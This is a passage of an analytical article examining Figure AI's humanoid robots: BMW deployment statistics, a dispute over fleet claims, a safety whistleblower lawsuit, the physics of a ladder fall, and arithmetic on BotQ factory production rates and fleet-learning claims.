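Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's previous model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three at a time on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

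The post also says that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Eleven months of such shifts would come to about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the reported 1,250, which would fill only 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. That fits the post's mention of six months of daily running and Figure's timeline, in which full deployment began about four months after the robots arrived. So the numbers are consistent, but only about half of the 11 months was regular shift work.

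At three parts a cycle, the robot took 30,000 cycles to load 90,000 parts, or roughly one cycle every 150 seconds. The job required 84-second cycles, which would have loaded about 160,000 parts in the same time. The robot may have been slow, or the line may often have stopped for other reasons, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Figure's targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift and to need no human intervention. At 24 cycles an hour, the accuracy target allows at most two bad cycles in a ten-hour shift. The post doesn't report how often the robot met either target, but it mentions "every intervention logged", so the company should have the data. With 30,000 cycles, a 99% success rate would have a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points if the cycles were independent.

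At BMW, the earlier robot's forearm failed more often than any other part, which Figure blames on tight packaging, the dexterity required and heat. This matters for climbing because the forearm has to pass the pull of the hand to the rest of the body, and the wrist motors were among the hardest-working in HRP-2's climbs. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03, removing a circuit board and the moving cables. The BMW hours don't show how well the new forearm lasts, particularly under climbing loads, which the old one never had to bear.

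### Fortune's questions about the "fleet"

In February 2025, Adcock wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson said only one Figure robot worked at the plant at any given time, Fortune reported on 6 April. Wilson said the robot practised outside production hours until some point in March, then moved to live production, where it did the same loading job.

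Wilson wouldn't say whether several robots took turns, so the word "fleet" may have had some basis. "End-to-end operations" is harder to defend as a description of one robot practising one task. BMW referred questions about the difference to Adcock, and neither he nor Figure's representatives answered Fortune before publication.

Figure's later post on the deployment doesn't mention the dispute, but its timeline fits BMW's account of an initial testing period. According to the post, the project later moved on to regular production work, so Fortune's suggestion that the robot workforce might be "as much hype as reality" seems to describe the later months less well than February.

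The dispute was about the scale of the work, and BMW didn't say that anyone was secretly steering the robot. The dispute is therefore only weak evidence against Adcock's description of the ladder climb, but it gives some reason to want outside confirmation when he makes a short, broad claim. Unlike the BMW work, the ladder clip has no customer for a journalist to ask.

### Figure 03's new job

BMW has since given Figure 03 a different task at Spartanburg, sorting parts in the logistics area, as Boeriu (2026) reported in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* on 26 June. Parts arrive mixed in large containers, and the robot moves them one by one onto trolleys in the order assembly workers need them. An automated train or transport robot then takes the trolleys to the line, according to Küstür (2026) in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu*.

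Perception looks harder in this job than in the old one, because the robot has to tell different parts apart and find them in a jumble. Placement may be easier if a trolley allows more error than the welding fixture's 5 mm.

It is less clear how far the work has progressed. Carscoops' *BMW’s Newest American Worker Is A Robot That Looks Eerily Human* (2026) treats the robot as a new employee, while eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW's work with humanoids at Spartanburg and Leipzig as testing. Hours, error rates and interventions for Figure 03's job don't seem to be public yet. If Figure publishes them, they will mostly cover sorting on a level floor.

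### A fall from two metres

A robot that drops a towel in a home can pick it up again. If a 60 kg robot comes off a ladder and its centre of mass drops 2 m, the energy of the fall is

E = m·g·h = 60 × 9.8 × 2 ≈ 1,200 joules

The robot reaches the ground at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The average force is the energy of the fall divided by the distance over which the robot stops. Three centimetres of padding would give about 40,000 N, while a crash mat that compresses by half a metre would give about 2,400 N. Soft coverings on the robot can help with a bump in a kitchen, but they can't do much to protect the robot, or someone holding the foot of the ladder, in a fall like this.

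Stopping the robot is also harder at height. In the home trials, a person could end a trial when something looked unsafe. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, a robot on a ladder may let go or fold at the knees. Gears that lock without power could keep the fingers closed, but the arms and legs would have to hold too. A robot meant for ladders probably needs a stop that freezes it in position and a way to get it down afterwards.

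### The safety lawsuit

Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He says he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Figure had dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025).

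Gruendel also accuses the company of rejecting several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Gruendel is seeking lost pay and punitive damages, among other things, according to a legal commentary by DDG. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since the filing, so his claims remain allegations.

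*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that the impact tests in the complaint used Figure 02, so their results may not apply to Figure 03. The tests also don't address falls. A moving arm can hurt someone because its motors are strong, and engineers can limit its speed or force, but a falling robot can hurt someone through its weight alone. The lawsuit matters for ladders mainly because it raises questions about how Figure weighs safety advice against the pace of development, and mistakes in that judgment are more dangerous when a robot works above people.

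### What a counted ladder test would need

The home trials show that Figure can run hundreds of attempts, count the failures and publish a 56% success rate. It could do the same for the ladder. But the home rate isn't an estimate for climbing, or even an upper or lower limit, because a rigid rung is easier to handle than a crumpled towel but has to support the robot's weight.

A ladder test would have the same grouping problem as the homes. If Figure made 140 attempts and ρ were 0.3, twenty attempts on each of seven ladders would be equivalent to about 21 independent attempts, while two on each of seventy ladders would be equivalent to about 108. By the same calculation, LadderMan's thirty climbs on three ladders were equivalent to about eight, so its success rate on ladders in general is less certain than the earlier intervals suggest. Figure wouldn't need to buy seventy ladders, since a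 frame with adjustable rungs and angle could provide most of the variation.

Figure could also keep its rule about safety interventions. The robot would climb with a slack rope attached, and any attempt in which the rope went tight would count as a failure, even if the robot recovered and reached the top.

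## What "one robot per hour" means

Figure announced the hourly production rate on 29 April 2026, three months before some outlets reported it alongside the ladder climb. The date comes from Machine Herald's *Figure AI Says Its BotQ Factory Now Builds One Humanoid Per Hour* (2026), an article written by an AI model. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) followed a day later. Figure's post also covered the stair-climbing upgrade to System 0, which may be why reporters later put production and climbing together.

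Figure gave these numbers for BotQ, its factory in California:

| Measure | Figure's number in April |
|---|---|
| Production rate | From one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days |
| Figure 03 robots delivered | Over 350 |
| Robots that passed the final inspection first time | Over 80% |
| Battery packs that passed first time | 99.3% |
| Battery packs shipped | Over 500 |
| Actuators (the motor units that move the joints) | Over 9,000, of more than 10 types |
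| Tests on each finished robot | Over 80 |

The counts are roughly consistent. When Figure introduced the factory, it said its supply chain could grow to 100,000 robots or 3,000,000 actuators, which is 30 actuators per robot. At that ratio, 9,000 actuators would supply 300 robots, slightly short of 350, but both April numbers are minimums, and Figure may count the small actuators in the hands separately. The 500 battery packs leave about 150 for spares, testing and unfinished robots.

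### How Figure sped up the line

Some of the increase came from redesigning the robot. In *BotQ*, the post that introduced the factory, Figure attributed much of Figure 02's assembly time to its many parts and to slow machining. For Figure 03, the company combined parts and switched to moulding, casting and stamping. Some parts that had taken over a week to machine now took less than 20 seconds. The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* covered the plans on 20 March 2025, more than a year before Figure reached the hourly rate.

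Moulds are expensive, so moulding parts only makes sense at high volume. A $50,000 mould, for example, adds $500 to the cost of each part if the company builds 100 robots, but only $5 if it builds 10,000. In *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, Koetsier puts the total cut in component costs from Figure 02 to Figure 03 at 90%.

A production line can't finish robots faster than its slowest stage. If three stages take 40, 55 and 90 minutes, a robot comes off the end every 90 minutes. With a second bench, the slowest stage can finish a robot every 45 minutes on average, and the 55-minute stage becomes the limit. Figure set up dedicated lines for the robot's critical modules, so workers can build batteries and actuators while others assemble robots. At 30 actuators per robot, the actuator lines have to finish an actuator every two minutes to keep up with one robot an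 hour.

Faulty parts also slow a line down, because someone has to take the robot apart. If 1% of actuators were bad, a robot with 30 actuators would have a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99^30). Figure therefore checked hundreds of suppliers against its standards for incoming parts and put more than 50 inspection points along the line to catch bad subassemblies before they went into a robot.

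Factory software connects over 150 workstations and stores each component's test results, which should help engineers trace a faulty robot back to a bad batch of parts. Figure also automated some of the work, including testing battery cells and greasing gearboxes. In 2025 it promised that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year, but its April account of the faster line doesn't mention any doing so.

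The finished robots then squat, jog and do shoulder presses, repeating the exercises thousands of times. Manufacturers call this burn-in, and they do it to make weak parts fail at the factory, since electronics and mechanical parts often fail either very early or after long wear. None of the exercises Figure names makes the robot hang from its hands, so passing them doesn't show that it can hold on to a ladder.

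First-pass yield is the share of units that pass inspection without rework. A yield of 80% is well below the battery line's 99.3%, but a robot has many more ways to fail than a battery. If a robot had to pass 80 independent tests, each with the same chance of success, an 80% yield would mean passing each test 99.7% of the time. At one robot an hour, a robot would need repair about every five hours. If each repair took ten hours, two repair benches would be in constant use. The failed robots aren't scrapped, but Figure doesn't say whether its hourly rate counts them before or after repair.

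### From an hourly pace to a yearly total

Figure's hourly rate is a cycle time, the time between one finished robot and the next while the line is running. Building each robot takes much longer. If a robot spent 120 hours in assembly and testing on a line that never stopped, about 120 robots would be on the line at any moment.

Figure wrote that it had "successfully demonstrated" the hourly cycle time its production targets required. A factory can demonstrate a cycle time during a single shift when all the parts are in stock and nothing breaks. Yearly output also depends on how long the factory can sustain that pace and how many hours it runs, and the post gives neither.

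| Assumption | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| One an hour, day and night, all year | 8,760 |
| One an hour, two 8-hour shifts on 250 days | 4,000 |
| One an hour, one 8-hour shift on 250 days | 2,000 |
| Stated capacity of BotQ's first line | Up to 12,000 |

Even running nonstop, a factory that finishes one robot an hour would reach only 73% of the stated capacity. Making 12,000 a year would require finishing one every 44 minutes, day and night. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026) summarises a 13 February interview in which Adcock said that the factory was finishing a robot every three hours and that he expected one every 30 minutes within a few months. At that pace, three 8-hour shifts a day for 250 days would produce exactly 12,000 robots. Figure may have calculated its capacity this way, but it hasn't published the calculation.

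The 24-fold improvement in Figure's post assumes a 24-hour day. If the factory worked a single eight-hour shift, going from one robot a day to one an hour would be an eightfold increase, which would still be big for four months' work.

Judging by the February numbers, Adcock seems to have been counting working hours. At one robot every three hours, Figure would have built 224 robots that month by working around the clock, or about 53 by running one 8-hour shift on each of the 20 weekdays. Koetsier estimates that about 60 shipped, which is much closer to the single-shift total, though shipments can lag behind production.

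### How many robots Figure has built

Adcock announced on 23 July that BotQ had built its 1,000th Figure 03, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. Figure marked the occasion with a gold-finished robot. Counting from 350 on 29 April, that is 650 robots in 85 days:

650 / 85 ≈ 7.6 robots a day

Building 650 robots in 85 days is a pace of about 2,800 a year. At one robot per hour, 650 robots would take 650 of the 2,040 hours in that period, so the line either ran at the hourly pace for about a third of the time or ran longer at a slower pace. Output averaged nearly 11 robots for each of the roughly 60 weekdays. One 8-hour shift at the hourly pace would produce only 8, so Figure must have run longer hours or sometimes gone faster.

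The average of 7.6 robots a day supports Figure's claim of a large increase, since it started from one a day. But it is well below the 24 a day that a reader might infer from "one robot per hour". The exact average depends on how many robots Figure meant by "over 350". If it had already delivered 390 by 29 April, the average falls to 7.2 a day.

Both totals come from Figure. Outside estimates are rougher, and the one for April looks too high. The research firm Omdia estimated about 150 shipments for all of 2025. Koetsier's estimates for 2026 are 60 for February, 120 for March and potentially 240 for April. Those three months would total 420, more than the roughly 350 robots Figure reported near the end of April, even without counting any from January or 2025.

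Adcock may also have missed one of his own targets. In Sourcery's interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, which seems to date from spring 2026, he said that production had reached a record in March and that he aimed to triple it by May. If March's output was close to Koetsier's 120, the target was about 360 robots a month, but the average between the April and July counts was about 230. Figure could have built 360 in May, but then it would have averaged just over five a day for the rest of the period.

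There is less information about production since July. In a podcast interview published on 16 November, Adcock said that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. If the factory had kept up its earlier pace, it would have built about 1,900 by then. His phrase fits that total, but it would also fit 1,300, so we can't tell from it whether production sped up or slowed down.

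He also said that BotQ could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate. That would require one every 13 minutes around the clock, about 14 times the pace between April and July. It may be possible with more lines and shifts, but no published count comes close.

### Rivals' output

AGIBOT, the Chinese company whose A3 Ultra climbed stairs in November, builds robots much faster than Figure. AGIBOT (2026) announced its 10,000th humanoid on 30 March, and Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* (2026) reports that the company reached 15,000 in June. That is 54 to 79 robots a day, depending on the date in June, or roughly seven to ten times Figure's average. The June total may include other machines, because the report refers to robots rather than humanoids. Some of AGIBOT's robots may also be simpler to build than a Figure 03.

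The American company Boston Dynamics unveiled the production version of its electric Atlas in January. According to AlgeriaTech, it has committed all the Atlas robots it builds in 2026 to Google DeepMind and a centre run by Hyundai, its majority owner. AlgeriaTech doesn't say how many there will be. Hyundai is planning a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. That number is a capacity, so it can be compared with BotQ's 12,000 but not with the 1,000 robots that Figure had actually built.

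### Where the robots go

According to Figure's April post, robots shipped from BotQ go to internal research groups, data collection, work on household chores and the development of commercial uses. "Shipped" and "delivered" don't necessarily mean that customers receive the robots, and a robot can count as shipped after moving to another building on the same campus. The robots outnumber the 700 to 800 people Figure employs there, by Adcock's November account.

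Few of Figure's robots are known to be with customers. BMW is the best-known customer. Modern Robotics & A.I. also names the retail group Catalyst Brands, and notes that Figure has published few deployment numbers. Figure had built 1,000 robots by July, but we can infer very little from that about how many it has sold or leased.

Koetsier takes the growth in production as a sign that Figure believes its robot is ready for wider use, but Adcock's remarks to Sourcery suggest more caution. He said he could place many robots with commercial customers "if they were already ready", and expected to send a larger batch to several customers during the year. For homes, he wanted a robot to work seven to ten hours every day without failures or human help. Figure seems to be building robots before they can do the jobs it wants to sell them for, which is reasonable if it needs them for development.

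### Does a larger fleet learn faster?

Figure argues that it needs the robots because more of them produce more data for Helix, which leads to better software and makes the robots more useful. In its April post, Figure introduced the stair-climbing version of System 0 with the sentence "Our capabilities are growing with fleet size."

Stair climbing is a poor example of this, because Figure trained that policy in simulation and needed physical robots only to test the result, not hundreds of them. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, would gain 10,000 hours of experience daily. Figure's 200,000 simulated environments gain 200,000 hours for every hour of simulated time, as much as the fleet would in 20 days. An hour on a real robot is worth more, since it includes effects that the simulator leaves out, but doing housework wouldn't teach System 0 much about climbing rungs.

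Data from the fleet could help Systems 1 and 2 more, because they have to recognise and handle objects in many different rooms. In the February interview, Adcock called data the main bottleneck and said Figure would spend at least $100 million on it in 2026. He also said the data had to match what Helix receives from its sensors and the movements it can command. Recordings from Figure's own robots meet this requirement automatically, which supports the company's argument.

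But in the same interview he said that large-scale teleoperation wouldn't be enough, and that Figure planned to learn from people. Helix 2.5 followed that plan by pretraining on human behaviour. People can record themselves doing chores, so collecting this data doesn't depend on the factory building more robots.

Building more robots also doesn't fix a shortage of computing power. In September, Nscale, a London cloud company, agreed to an initial $3.5 billion computing deal with Figure. In the announcement of the deal, Adcock said Figure was "largely constrained by data and compute". He had already told Sourcery that he saw humanoids as an intelligence problem, not a manufacturing one. If he is right, doubling the factory's output wouldn't come close to doubling how fast the robots improve.

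A large fleet is much more useful for finding rare faults. If a part fails once in 10,000 hours of use, one robot working ten hours a day would show the fault about once every three years, while 350 robots would show it about once every three days. Figure says that running more robots for longer revealed failures it hadn't seen before, and that it now sends records of failures to its engineers. This is probably the strongest part of its case, though it concerns reliability more than new skills.

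Adcock told Sourcery that the first Figure robot ran for about an hour before a fault and that Figure 02 had about one fault a day. He said Figure 03's faults were weekly "across the fleet". He probably meant about one a week per robot, since he also said that total faults were rising as the fleet grew. At that rate, 1,000 robots would have about 143 faults a day, enough to keep a large repair team busy.

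On a ladder, a fault of that kind would be a smaller danger than a missed rung. If a robot ran for 50 hours a week and a climb lasted one minute, the chance of a fault during the climb would be about 1 in 3,000. Climbing probably strains the motors more than housework does, so the real risk would be higher, but it would probably still be well below the failure rate of LadderMan's robot, which failed in eight of 30 climbs.

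High production may have helped with the August climb by giving the engineers robots they could risk breaking. A team with hundreds of cheaper robots can worry less about falls than a team with one expensive prototype, and it can let several robots practise at once. Ten robots could make five attempts each, perhaps in an afternoon. By the earlier calculation, those fifty attempts would very likely produce at least one successful clip, even at a 5% success rate. This makes it more important for Figure to say how many attempts it made as its fleet grows.
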